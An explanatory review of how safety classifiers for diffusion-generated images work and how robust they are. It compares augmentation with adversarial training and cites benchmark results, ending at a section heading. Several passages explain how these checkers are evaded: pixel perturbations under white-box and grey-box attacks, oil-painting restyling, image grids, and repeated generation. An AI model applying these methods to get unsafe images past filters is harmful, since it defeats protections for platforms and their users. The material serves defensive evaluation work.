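# Adversarial and augmentation training of unsafe-image classifiers for diffusion outputs

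## How checkers of generated images work and how their robustness is measured

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, usually guided by a written prompt. Stable Diffusion, released to the public in 2022, is the best-known open example. These models can produce nudity, gore and other material that a provider does not want to show, so many systems add an output checker, a classifier that inspects the finished image and determines whether the user may see it. Checkers sometimes misclassify images whose style or layout was missing from their training data. Someone can also cause an error deliberately by changing the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice.

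Researchers have two main ways to retrain a checker against such failures. Augmentation adds altered copies of training images (cropped, restyled, composited, noised), often along with more generated images. Adversarial training uses perturbations recomputed at each training step to maximise the current model's error. The published figures for the two methods are hard to compare without knowing what type of checker they describe, what information and access the attacker had, and how the researchers calculated them.

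### From prompt to decision

The code for Stable Diffusion's safety filter is public, and Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out the filter's steps from version 1.4 in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*. After the model generates an image, and before the user sees it, the software passes the image to CLIP, a pair of OpenAI networks, one for images and one for text. Each network turns its input into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. OpenAI trained the pair on about 400 million captioned images so that an image and a caption that fits it have embeddings close together. The image network, called the image encoder, takes a copy of the generated image shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels and produces its embedding, which has 768 numbers in the version most checkers use.

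The filter also stores 17 embeddings, each made in advance from a short text that names an unwanted concept. It compares the image's embedding u with each stored embedding v by cosine similarity, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which reaches 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. Each concept has its own threshold, and if the image's similarity to any concept exceeds that concept's threshold, the user gets a black rectangle instead of the image.

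Hugging Face's published code for this filter scores each concept as similarity minus threshold plus an adjustment, and blocks the image if any score is above zero. The adjustment is normally zero, but three further "special care" embeddings can raise it to 0.01, which makes the filter slightly stricter on all 17 concepts. According to a comment in the code, a larger adjustment makes the filter stronger but also blocks more harmless images. All checkers have this trade-off.

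This filter relies entirely on CLIP and hand-set thresholds to tell safe images from unsafe ones, and was not itself trained for the task. Its concepts are released only as numbers. In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, a proposed text for the model's documentation, natolambert says the concepts are hidden to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer.

### Heads, detectors and judges

Most other checkers that use CLIP replace the stored concepts with a head, a small classifier that reads the embedding. The standard example is the detector from LAION, an organisation that publishes very large sets of captioned web images and supplied the detector so that users could filter them. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, describe it as a three-layer head on a frozen CLIP encoder that outputs one score between 0 and 1, and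 they count scores above 0.7 as unsafe. The head was trained on about 240,000 images. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, report that LAION later used the detector to remove 176 million images from its LAION-5B collection, about 3 percent of the total.

Q16, a checker for "morally negative" pictures, compares an image's embedding with two text embeddings that its developers tuned on labelled images. Croce and colleagues built a checker without a head. It keeps 1,500 labelled reference images and gives each new picture the label of the one it most resembles. All these designs rely mostly on the encoder. This matters for hardening because retraining the head changes only how the checker divides up the embedding space. It doesn't stop a small pixel change from moving an image's embedding far across that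 space.

NudeNet uses an older approach. Its developers trained a whole Xception image network on roughly 160,000 automatically labelled pictures, without building on a general-purpose encoder. It is small and fast, and it detects only nudity.

The newest design is the vision-language judge, a model that reads an image and a written policy and answers in text whether the image is safe. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), from Google, describes one with 4 billion parameters. Its input is the image, one policy (for instance a ban on explicit sexual acts) and a question that it must answer with "Yes" or "No". The software then turns the answer into a probability of violation:

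p = (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

Here LL is the log-likelihood that the model assigns to each word, T is a temperature that sharpens or flattens the result, and α pulls uncertain cases towards one half. With T at 1 and α at 0, p is the probability of "Yes" divided by the total probability of both words. The operator can then pick a threshold for p, as with a classification head.

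General-purpose models do not always give a clear answer of "safe" or "unsafe". In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested LLaVA, InstructBLIP and GPT-4V as judges. They trained a smaller language model to sort the replies into safe, unsafe and uncertain, and counted refusals as unsafe.

A judge can follow a new policy without retraining, which *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) presents as its main advantage over static classifiers. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well judges do this, using 265 images, each paired with between seven and eight policies on average. For 262 of the images, the right answer was "block" under some policies and "pass" under others. Many judges that did passably on ordinary scoring failed to change their answer when the policy changed. Judges can also be slow. Song and colleagues timed a small open model that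 reasons in writing before it answers at 20 seconds per image, compared with about one second for GPT-5.4 and 0.16 seconds for their own 7-billion-parameter model. Because the label "unsafe" depends on the policy in force, any accuracy figure for a checker applies only to the policy used to score it.

### Scores on untouched images

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that a checker classifies correctly. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two people labelled 400 generated images and settled their disagreements by discussion. The Stable Diffusion filter matched their labels on 59.0 percent of the images, the classifier from an earlier project called Unsafe Diffusion on 73.5 percent, and the Moderation API service on 89.2 percent. The filter probably scored low partly because it checks for sexual concepts, and images can be unsafe in other ways. Human labels are also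 somewhat unreliable. Qu and colleagues report an agreement score of 0.47 among their three annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a difference of a percentage point or two between checkers may mean nothing.

A single accuracy figure combines two errors with very different consequences, missing unsafe images and blocking safe ones. The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of unsafe images that the checker blocks. The false-positive rate is the share of safe images that it wrongly blocks. Leu and colleagues measured false positives by running checkers on sets that contained only safe pictures. On 11,685 photographs without people, the LAION detector blocked one and the Stable Diffusion filter blocked 131, or 1.1 percent. On web photographs of people, the LAION detector's rate rose to 7.5 percent. The false-positive rate therefore depends on the images as well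 as the checker. It can also mislead when reported alone, because a checker that never blocks anything has a rate of zero. False positives still matter in practice. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023), which edited images to remove unsafe content, left the built-in filter out of its measurements because the filter blocked too many harmless images.

Lowering the threshold raises both the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises performance across all thresholds as the area under a plot of the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUC is useful for comparing designs, but it does not measure how a checker performs at the threshold its operator chose.

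F1 is the most common score in this literature and the easiest to misread, because it doesn't show what share of safe images a checker blocks. It combines recall with precision, the share of blocked images that really are unsafe, as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). On Google's internal test for violence, GPT-4o mini had a recall of 100 percent, a precision of 40.2 percent and an F1 of 57.3. ShieldGemma 2 had a recall of 90.4 percent, a precision of 80.3 percent and an F1 of 85.0. Since 32 percent of the test images were violating, GPT-4o mini's false-positive rate was about 70 percent and ShieldGemma 2's was about 10 percent.

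F1 also depends on the share of unsafe images in the test set. For a checker with a true-positive rate of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 10 percent, reducing that share from one in three to one in a hundred, which is closer to ordinary traffic, lowers precision to about 8 percent and F1 to about 15. On a test set that is half unsafe, blocking everything gives an F1 of 67. Separate rates for safe and unsafe images, where researchers report them, are therefore more useful than any combined score.

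### Perturbations and attackers

An adversarial example is an image x plus a small perturbation δ computed to make a classifier wrong. In the usual formulation, the attacker looks for the δ that maximises the classifier's loss L(x + δ, y), where y is the correct label, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. The maximum norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, however many pixels change, and the limit ε is called the perturbation budget. Colour values in an image file run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value move by at most 8 steps, about 3 percent of the range.

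Qu and colleagues used a perturbation limit of 0.01, or about 2.5/255, while Croce and colleagues used 8/255 on their unsafe-image tests. The second limit is about three times as large, so the resulting percentages are not directly comparable. Maximum-norm limits this small also exclude edits such as cropping a picture or repainting it in oils, which change many pixel values by far more than 8/255 even though a person sees the same content.

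Researchers use a few standard algorithms to estimate the effect of the worst permitted δ. FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, finds the direction that raises the loss for each pixel value and moves every value by ε in that direction in a single step. PGD, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps of this kind and brings the image back within the budget after each one. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size as it runs, so the outcome depends less on the researcher's settings.

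None of these attacks is sure to find the worst perturbation, so a checker's measured score is an upper limit on its true robustness, and a weak attack overstates that robustness. In *UnsafeBench*, the Stable Diffusion filter kept 60 percent of its correct answers on real photographs under FGSM but none under PGD at the same perturbation budget. Averaging over several attacks also overstates robustness, because a real attacker would use whichever one works.

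The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole checker, including its gradients, which show how each pixel affects the output. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has the encoder but lacks the head or the reference images. Croce and colleagues regard this as the realistic case for many systems, since CLIP is public and operators build on it but keep the rest private. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the attack on a substitute model and then tries it on the real checker, hoping that both make the same mistakes. A query attack uses only the checker's answers to repeated attempts. Any of these attacks is adaptive if the attacker knows which defence is in place and has designed the attack around it.

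The LAION detector's measured robustness depends heavily on what the attacker knows. The detector correctly classified 99.6 percent of Croce and colleagues' unsafe images without an attack, 28.2 percent under their grey-box attack at 8/255, and none under a white-box attack at the same budget. The grey-box figure alone would suggest that the detector has some robustness, but it classified those images correctly only because the attacker didn't know its head.

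In principle, a white-box attacker can find anything that a transfer or query attacker can find at the same budget. If a query attack does better in an experiment, then probably either the white-box attack was badly run or the defence made the gradients uninformative. Croce and colleagues therefore checked their white-box results by running a query method called Square Attack on their hardened models, and it did no better.

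### Counting the survivors

Robust accuracy is the share of attacked images that the checker still classifies correctly. It means little without knowing the attack, its budget, and how the attacked images were chosen. Qu and colleagues sampled only from images that each classifier already got right, so their robust accuracy is one minus the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked images whose classification the attack flips.

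Suppose a checker classifies 800 of 1,000 images correctly, and an attack flips 400 of those correct answers. Its clean accuracy is 0.80, and its conditional robust accuracy, the share of correct answers that survive the attack, is 0.50. Its overall robust accuracy is 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40, since it is still right on only 400 of the 1,000 images. The 200 images it misjudged before the attack should also count as failures, because someone whose unsafe image already passes has no need to perturb it.

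The correction can reverse a ranking. A second checker with a clean accuracy of 0.95 and a conditional robust accuracy of 0.45 looks weaker under attack than the one above, but its overall robust accuracy is higher, at 0.43 against 0.40. Comparing conditional scores is risky when a defence changes clean accuracy, because if a checker starts to misclassify its hardest images without any attack, those images no longer count in its conditional score. Croce and colleagues avoid this problem by calculating robust accuracy over all the test images, so their figures need no correction.

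They also treat safe and unsafe images separately, and state whether each attack tries to change the checker's verdict from unsafe to safe or the reverse. Someone trying to evade a checker needs the change from unsafe to safe. Overall robustness to that change is the true-positive rate multiplied by the share of initially blocked images that stay blocked under attack. A checker could score very poorly on this measure even if it classifies perturbed safe images very well.

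### Who controls the pixels

All these measurements assume that the attacker can edit the image after it is made and before the checker reads it. People can do this if they upload a file to a website, or if they put it on the open web, where the compiler of a training set may collect it and run the LAION detector on it. The file may well be a diffusion image they made at home. They control every pixel value, so they could make changes within a budget such as 8/255.

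A user of a hosted generator has much less control. The provider generates the picture on its own machines, where a checker can inspect it before the user receives anything. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes such a system, in which some safeguards block requests before generation begins and others classify images. The user supplies a prompt and sometimes an input image, which can affect the subject, style and composition, but cannot choose the value of a particular pixel. Changing a few words of the prompt usually changes the picture a great deal, and no ε limits the size of the change. The natural measurement is therefore the share of unsafe outputs, over a stated set of prompts, that the checker lets through.

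Supplying an input image gives a user only indirect control over the image that is checked. The user can perturb the input, but the generator produces a new image from it, so a pattern computed to mislead the checker would have to survive that process. Some patterns may survive, but robust accuracy on directly perturbed files does not show whether they do. People who run an open model on their own computer control the software that contains the filter, so a checker's robustness starts to matter only when they send the image somewhere else.

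Most published robustness figures, including those of Qu and colleagues and of Croce and colleagues, come from perturbing image files directly. They describe an upload filter fairly well. For a hosted generator, they may understate the checker's robustness, because the tests allow pixel changes that the user cannot make. They may also overstate it, because a checker that withstands every change of 8 steps per pixel may still miss an explicit scene in the style of an oil painting.

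## The case for wider training data: generated, stylized and composite images

When a checker misses an unsafe image from a hosted generator, it is usually because of the image's style, its layout or the size of the unsafe part. The simplest explanation is that developers trained the checker on images unlike the ones it now has to classify. NudeNet, Q16 and the LAION detector all learned from images that people had photographed or drawn, and operators later used them on the output of diffusion models. If this explanation is right, the straightforward remedy is to collect and label images like those the checker will classify, then retrain it on them.

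### The same checkers on real and generated images

The best-known evidence comes from *UnsafeBench*, which Qu and colleagues first posted in 2024 and published in 2025. They turned 11 unsafe categories from OpenAI's DALL·E content policy into 158 search terms. They used these terms to search LAION-5B for real-world images and Lexica, a public gallery of images made mostly with Stable Diffusion, for generated ones. The searches returned 12,932 images. Annotators discarded 2,786 that they could not judge, such as blurred ones, and nearly three-quarters of the discards came from Lexica. That left 10,146 images, 4,048 of them unsafe. Agreement among the annotators was moderate and about the same for both sources.

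The cleanest comparison is on sexual content, which most of the checkers cover. The last row of the table, added for reference, is calculated from the published image counts.

| Checker | Labelled safety images used in training | F1, real images | F1, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion filter | none | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| LAION detector | real | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | real | 0.650 | 0.596 |
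| Unsafe Diffusion classifier | 800 generated | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| LLaVA | general-purpose model | 0.674 | 0.866 |
| InstructBLIP | general-purpose model | 0.796 | 0.757 |
| GPT-4V | general-purpose model | 0.866 | 0.827 |
| Blocking every image | – | 0.817 | 0.757 |

The first three checkers lost between 5 and 11 points on generated images, while the Unsafe Diffusion classifier, which was trained only on generated images, gained 12. This is the strongest evidence for the training-data explanation, because if generated images were simply harder to classify, this classifier should have done worse on them too. It uses CLIP embeddings, as the LAION detector does, so the embeddings of generated images must contain enough information to recognise nudity, which the LAION detector's head apparently doesn't use well. LLaVA gained even more, which the explanation does not predict, since nobody had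 trained it on labelled unsafe images of either kind.

Part of each drop occurs because F1 depends on the share of images that are unsafe. In the sexual category, that share was 69 percent for real images and 61 percent for generated ones. If the Stable Diffusion filter had caught 80 percent of unsafe images and blocked the same proportion of safe ones in both sets, its F1 would still have dropped by about two points, compared with the actual drop of eleven. Blocking every generated image would have produced a higher F1 than the filter did.

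In several other categories, the share of unsafe images changes too much for a fair comparison. Q16's F1 on shocking images rose from 0.630 to 0.836, but the unsafe share rose from 27 to 72 percent. On hateful images, its F1 fell from 0.641 to 0.336 while the unsafe share fell from 22 to 10 percent. Violence is more informative because the unsafe share was slightly higher among the generated images, which should have raised F1. Instead, Q16's F1 fell from 0.693 to 0.612 and GPT-4V's from 0.774 to 0.712.

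### Oil paintings and grids

Qu and colleagues grouped the misclassified images by their embeddings and looked at the picture nearest the centre of each group. The generated images that checkers wrongly passed often showed nudity or violence in an artistic style, or combined several smaller pictures, usually four or nine, in a grid. Checkers rarely passed real photographs of nudity. The annotators had labelled images by content regardless of style, although people disagree about whether painted nudity should count as unsafe.

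They then tested the two features directly. They began with 40 real photographs that the relevant checkers had classified correctly (NudeNet and the LAION detector for sexual images, Q16 for violent ones). They used Stable Diffusion to repaint each photograph in an oil-painting style at six strengths, and also rebuilt each one as grids of two, three and four pictures per side. After they removed cases where the repainting had changed the content, 17 originals and 153 variations remained. Accuracy generally fell as the style became stronger and the grid finer.

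The direction of this result is believable, but its size is very uncertain. Each curve is based on at most 17 originals, so a single image moves it by at least six percentage points. The selection also favours a decline. The checker had classified every original correctly, so the variations could only match that score or fall below it, and some originals probably passed by a margin so narrow that any edit would have changed the result. In a four-by-four grid, each picture is only 56 pixels wide at CLIP's input size, so the checker may have failed on grids because the content was too small to make out. In that case, training on more grids would help less than inspecting the image in pieces.

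### What nudity detectors get wrong on generated images

In *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) examined the detectors that researchers use to check whether they have removed a generator's ability to produce nudity. They tested NudeNet on equal numbers of nude and non-nude images from three sources. It caught 49.9 percent of the nude images in its own developers' dataset, 51.1 percent of those from LAION and 56.9 percent of those from Stable Diffusion. NudeNet missed about half of the nude images from each source, and did slightly better on generated images than on real ones.

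This seems to conflict with *UnsafeBench*, but the two tests used different parts of NudeNet. Qu and colleagues ran its whole-image classifier, while Liu and colleagues ran its detector of exposed body parts. NudeNet's dataset also contains drawings and explicit Japanese-style cartoons, so generated images may differ less from it than the label "real-world" suggests.

Q16's results fit the training-data explanation much better. Its recall fell from 38.7 percent on NudeNet's dataset to 23.3 percent on LAION images and 5.8 percent on generated ones. But its developers tuned it on pictures of harm, inequality and degradation, and Qu and colleagues did not consider sexual content within its scope. Its near-total failure on generated nudity therefore reflects its use outside its intended purpose at least as much as the effect of generated images.

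False alarms vary even more than misses. In Liu and colleagues' test, NudeNet's precision of 99.6 percent on generated images implies that it wrongly flagged only about 0.2 percent of the harmless ones. Papers on concept erasure (editing a generator so that it can no longer draw something) report far higher rates. In *VisualErase* (2026), NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 images from an edited generator under attack, while a stricter check for recognisable anatomy found none. Men's bare chests, covered people, armour, puppets and blur that resembled censorship all triggered NudeNet. The stricter check missed 4 of 19 genuine cases in a validation set, so a few of the 36 flags may have been right.

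*TEA* (2026) compares NudeNet with LlavaGuard, a vision-language judge built for image safety, on the same images generated by FLUX.1-dev. For one set of adversarial prompts, NudeNet flagged 67.9 percent of the images and LlavaGuard flagged 11.5 percent. Some of the gap could come from a stricter definition in NudeNet or from images that LlavaGuard missed. But in the paper's examples from an edited version of FLUX.1-dev, the people are clothed, and NudeNet flagged their shoulders, midriffs and upper chests.

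These results are compatible if borderline images are the hard ones to classify. Liu and colleagues' harmless pictures came from prompts without the nudity term, so most were probably easy to clear. A generator that can no longer draw nudity but is still prompted for it produces many pictures of bare skin, partial clothing and distorted bodies. Such pictures are rare in ordinary photograph collections and, labeled "safe", would be useful training examples for a checker.

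Researchers have mostly worked around the problem instead. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) raises NudeNet's threshold to 0.8 to reduce false positives, a change that must also let more real nudity through. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) uses a multimodal language model as its main evaluator and keeps NudeNet only for comparison with earlier work.

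### Retraining on generated images

To address the problems they had diagnosed, Qu and colleagues built PerspectiveVision, a vision-language model that judges image safety. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA on 80 percent of the *UnsafeBench* images and kept the rest for testing. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Each training example combined an image, a written list of unsafe categories and the correct answer. The researchers shuffled the list and randomly removed some categories that did not apply to the image. For every unsafe image, they also made a second example in which the list omitted the category the image violated and the correct answer was "safe". Because the same image appeared with both answers, the model could not get both right without using the list.

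On the held-out *UnsafeBench* images, PerspectiveVision reached an F1 of 0.844, compared with 0.717 for GPT-4V. A set of small heads on a CLIP encoder, trained on the same images as PerspectiveVision, reached 0.859. The comparison favors the trained models because their training images came from the same searches and the same three annotators as the test images, while GPT-4V was not trained on those annotators' labels.

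PerspectiveVision averaged 0.836 on five outside datasets, compared with 0.830 for GPT-4V and 0.752 for the CLIP heads. But three of the five, on pornography, self-harm and violent behaviour, contain only unsafe images, so a checker that blocked everything would get a perfect score on them. The other two mix safe and unsafe images. PerspectiveVision scored 0.557 and GPT-4V 0.532 on the photographs that Q16's developers had used, and 0.675 and 0.577 respectively on the 800 generated images behind the Unsafe Diffusion classifier. The result on generated images supports the case for generated training data, though PerspectiveVision's score was still well below its 0.844 on familiar sources.

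Qu and colleagues credit PerspectiveVision's gain on generated images to the generated half of its training set. They do not report results for a version trained only on the real half, which would settle the question. PerspectiveVision differs from the older checkers in its architecture, written policy and hand-made labels as well as its training images, so these other differences could explain some of the gain.

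Liu and colleagues also retrained a classifier, using a simpler design. They kept a CLIP encoder frozen and trained a head to detect nudity on 210,000 nude images and as many without nudity. Fewer than 8 percent of these images came from Stable Diffusion, and most of the others came from NudeNet's dataset. On the generated test set, the head detected 99.0 percent of the nude images, compared with 56.9 percent for NudeNet, and wrongly flagged fewer than 1 percent of the harmless ones. A modest share of generated training images was evidently enough for one generator and one subject. On the test images from NudeNet's own dataset, the head detected 99.2 percent of the nude images, but its precision implies that it also flagged about 13 percent of the harmless ones, compared with 0.5 percent for NudeNet. A higher threshold might have given a better balance.

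Both experiments drew most of their generated images from versions of Stable Diffusion, and generators have since changed. OpenAI's (2025) addendum to the GPT-4o system card describes that model's image generator as autoregressive, meaning that it builds a picture piece by piece instead of removing noise. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* gives a reason to expect classifiers to do worse on images from new generators. It reports that retraining fake-image detectors on pictures from newer multimodal generators improved them, but that the improvement carried over poorly from one generator to another. Detecting nudity probably depends less on generator-specific traces than detecting fakes does, so a safety checker may lose accuracy more slowly as generators change.

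A model that judges images against a written policy might need less retraining. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025) found that existing detectors generalised poorly to its generated images, and that multimodal models became much more accurate when their instructions explained why each type of image was risky. However, *InGuard* (2026), which surveys the common output checkers, advises that they may need adapting when used on generated images instead of natural ones.

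### How OpenAI built the DALL·E 3 classifier

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (October 2023) is the most detailed public account of this kind of training. It describes a checker for "racy" images (nudity and sexual content) that combined a frozen CLIP encoder with a small head. The checker is now old, but the card reports what each change to the training data achieved, which later disclosures do not.

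OpenAI began with inexpensive labels. It used a text classifier to sort users' prompts into safe and unsafe, then gave each generated image the label of its prompt. Many of these labels were wrong, because an unsafe prompt often produces a harmless picture. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* reports that 80 percent of the images Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large generated from 50 unsafe 4chan prompts were damaged, appearing as meaningless pixels or pictures of text. A classifier head trained on such labels learns to block these damaged images.

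OpenAI then relabelled the images using a Microsoft service that scores how likely a picture is to be racy. OpenAI did not trust the service's own yes-or-no labels, so it ranked the images by score, had people check 1,024 of them spread evenly along the ranking, and used the results to choose a threshold for relabelling the rest.

Labels from an automatic tool depend on how that tool defines unsafe content. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) used LlavaGuard to label 7.94 million generated images, and it flagged 1.2 percent. At least one of four judges flagged 14.7 percent of the pool. Human checks are therefore important, because they tie the threshold to a human standard.

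OpenAI then turned to images in which only a small area was offensive. It selected the 100,000 racy and 100,000 non-racy images that an earlier version of the classifier had scored most confidently, so that few labels would be wrong. It replaced a region covering 20 percent of each non-racy image with a racy picture and labelled the result unsafe. In a second copy of each non-racy image, it filled the same region with another non-racy picture and labelled the result safe.

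Those benign patches make pasted edges equally common in both classes, so the edges give no information about the label. The two copies share a background and a patch position and differ only in the patch's content. Without the benign patches, every image with a pasted rectangle would have been unsafe, and the head could have reached a low training error by detecting the rectangle's edges. In use, it would then have blocked harmless collages and missed small offensive areas with no visible border.

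The table shows the classifier's results after each successive change. The hard images are 64 racy pictures, many with small offensive regions. The alpha images come from an early trial with users, and the false-positive rate was measured on a separate benchmark.

| Version of the classifier | Hard images caught, of 64 | Alpha images caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from prompts | 1 | 73.5% | 22.3% |
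| Better training settings | 7 | 83.0% | 16.9% |
| Relabelled images | 24 | 89.8% | 9.6% |
| More relabelled images | 31 | 92.5% | 10.6% |
| Cut-paste images added | 41 | 92.5% | 10.4% |
| Three crops at inference | 50 | 93.9% | 10.4% |

Correcting the labels helped more than augmentation. Tuning and relabelling raised the number of hard images the classifier got right from 1 to 31 out of 64, and cut false positives by more than half. Adding the cut-paste images raised that number by another 10 without increasing false positives, but made no difference on the alpha images at the chosen threshold. Because there are only 64 hard images, each of these rates has a margin of error of roughly 10 to 12 percentage points.

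The last row reflects a change in how the checker crops images. CLIP takes a square input, and OpenAI had been using only the centre of each picture. This cut off the ends of wide and tall images, a problem that no training data could correct. OpenAI instead scored three overlapping squares and kept the highest score. With the original classifier, the same change had raised the number of hard images classified correctly only from 1 to 2, so the extra views were of little use until the head could recognise what was in them.

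When OpenAI added crops, the true-positive and false-positive rates on the benchmark stayed identical to the decimal for both the old and new classifiers. Extra crops should add at least a few false positives, because the highest of three scores can never be lower than the score for the centre alone. The most likely reason the rates didn't change is that the benchmark's images are square, which would make the three crops the same. If so, the table does not measure how many false positives the crops add on wide and tall images.

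### What companies have disclosed since

Later documents from OpenAI describe a different kind of checker and give less detail about its training. *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes a multimodal reasoning model, trained to apply written content policies, that inspects both the inputs and the finished image. OpenAI tested it with prompts designed to produce violating images. In the standard mode, 685 of 3,112 generated images broke the policy, and the image check caught 598 of them, or 87.3 percent. In a "thinking" mode, the generator produced fewer violating images, but the image check caught only 357 of 464, or 76.9 percent. Perhaps the violations that the generator still produced in this mode were subtler.

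A reasoning model supplied the reference labels in that test by consensus over ten judgements, so any blind spot it shares with the checker would not appear in the results. The 87 percent recall cannot be compared with the DALL·E 3 figures because the card gives no false-positive rate, and because the test used different images and a broader policy.

The September 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 reports only the outcome for the whole system. For adversarial prompts about sexual content, OpenAI found that the main model produced a safe image 10.4 percent of the time, the safeguards blocked 89.1 percent, and 0.52 percent would have shown the user an unsafe image. The unsafe-image rate for the previous generation was 2.07 percent, but the difference is not statistically significant on this test set. These numbers matter most to users, but they combine the prompt checks with the image check,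 so outsiders can't tell how much the image check contributes.

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes how the company gathers data for its free Moderation API, which accepts images as well as text. It lists de-identified real-world data, expert labels, synthetic examples aimed at known weaknesses, and active learning, in which developers pick out the examples most worth labelling. The accuracy figures cover text only. One text example uses the same reasoning as the benign patches. To stop the model from treating any mention of an ethnic or religious group as hateful, the developers filled insulting sentence templates with either such a group or a random object, such as a blanket. For an earlier version of the model, adding 69,000 synthetic examples of this kind raised average precision on hateful text from 0.417 to 0.551.

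None of these documents reports accuracy separately for photographs and generated images, although the training-data argument depends on that comparison. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* calls on the makers of classifiers for child abuse images to provide this breakdown. Fewer than five such products are on the market, and outsiders cannot legally assemble their own test set.

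### Typical variation and the worst case

Cut-paste is one of several alterations developers use, each of which teaches a classifier to ignore something different. Style transfer repaints a photograph but keeps its shapes, so a classifier that sees both versions with the same label has to rely less on skin texture and lighting. Random cropping varies the subject's position and size. Compression removes fine detail, which discourages reliance on faint pixel patterns that uploading would remove. Mixing parts of different images, as OpenAI did, teaches the classifier to respond to an unsafe region even when most of the picture is harmless.

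Wider training data helps only if the labels stay correct. A crop can remove the only offensive part of an image and leave a harmless picture labeled "unsafe". Strong repainting can do the same, which is why Qu and colleagues checked their oil paintings by hand. And if the encoder is frozen, training the head on altered images cannot recover detail that the encoder has dropped.

Augmentation minimises the average loss over alterations t that the developer draws at random, E[L(t(x), y)], where x is the image and y its correct label. An attacker looks for the single alteration with the highest loss, which can be very high even when the average is very low.

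Suppose a checker's score responds linearly to small pixel changes and each of n pixel values has the same influence w. Noise that randomly moves every value up or down by ε shifts the score by about εw√n, since most of the changes cancel. An attacker who knows the gradient can make every change push the score the same way, which shifts it by εwn. The attacker's shift is √n times larger, or about 388 times for a 224 by 224 image with three colour values per pixel (150,528 values in total). Real networks are not linear, and their pixels do not all have equal influence, but the reasoning holds approximately for small changes. Random sampling will practically never produce the attacker's pattern, however many noisy copies a developer adds to the training data.

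*UnsafeBench* shows the same gap. Under random noise limited to ε = 0.01, the five conventional checkers kept at least 99.9 percent of their correct answers. Under PGD with the same limit, they kept at most 0.3 percent, on real and generated images alike. The Unsafe Diffusion classifier was one of the five, so training on generated images had not protected it. These checkers already handled random noise almost perfectly, so more noise augmentation would have been pointless.

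Wider data may still help a little against weaker attacks such as FGSM. Of the generated images it had classified correctly before an FGSM attack, the Stable Diffusion filter still classified 35 percent correctly under attack, compared with 60 percent for real images. The LAION detector's figures were 45 and 60 percent. Qu and colleagues found that the conventional checkers tended to be less confident about generated images, which puts those images closer to the boundary between safe and unsafe. Training on generated images could move them further from that boundary.

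The averaging argument doesn't predict the robustness reported for PerspectiveVision. Qu and colleagues fine-tuned it on ordinary labelled images, without adversarial examples, and report that under PGD it kept 92.6 percent of its correct answers on the *UnsafeBench* test images and 88.6 percent on the outside set of generated images. Before fine-tuning, LLaVA kept 71.2 percent on real images and 58.7 percent on generated ones. How far this gain can be trusted depends heavily on whether the attack was strong enough to find the model's errors.

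Changes in style and layout have no equivalent of the perturbation bound ε, and no one can compute which oil painting, for example, is most likely to fool a checker. A persistent user can still search for an unsafe image that gets through by generating many. If a checker misses 1 percent of unsafe images and the misses are independent, someone who generates 100 unsafe images has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through. Halving the miss rate with better training data would lower that chance to 39 percent.

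## The case for adversarial training: learning from worst-case perturbations

Adversarial training builds the attacker's search for the worst perturbation into the training itself, so that the checker learns to withstand what the search finds. The goal is a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here f_θ is the checker with weights θ, x is an image, y is its correct label, and E is the average over the training set. The inner maximisation is the problem the attacker solves, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the perturbed images. Augmentation replaces the maximum with an average over random alterations.

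### One training step

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so developers approximate it with PGD. Suppose the budget is 4/255 and the current batch includes an unsafe picture. The software starts with a perturbation δ of zero or small random values and repeatedly applies PGD's update, with a small step size α:

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇_δ L(f_θ(x + δ), y)), −ε, ε)

After several rounds, the software stops changing the image. It computes the loss on the perturbed picture, still labeled "unsafe", and adjusts the weights θ to reduce that loss. This changes the checker slightly, so the worst perturbation probably changes too, and the software computes a new one from scratch when the same picture comes up again.

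Each round requires a full pass forwards and backwards through the network. With ten rounds, a training step takes about eleven times as much computation as an ordinary one, which is a serious burden when training a large network from scratch. It matters much less when a developer only adjusts an existing network. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) used ten rounds in *Robust CLIP* and went through ImageNet, a standard set of about 1.2 million labelled photographs, only twice. They estimate that this took about 0.2 percent of the computation used to train CLIP.

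### What the worst case does to a linear score

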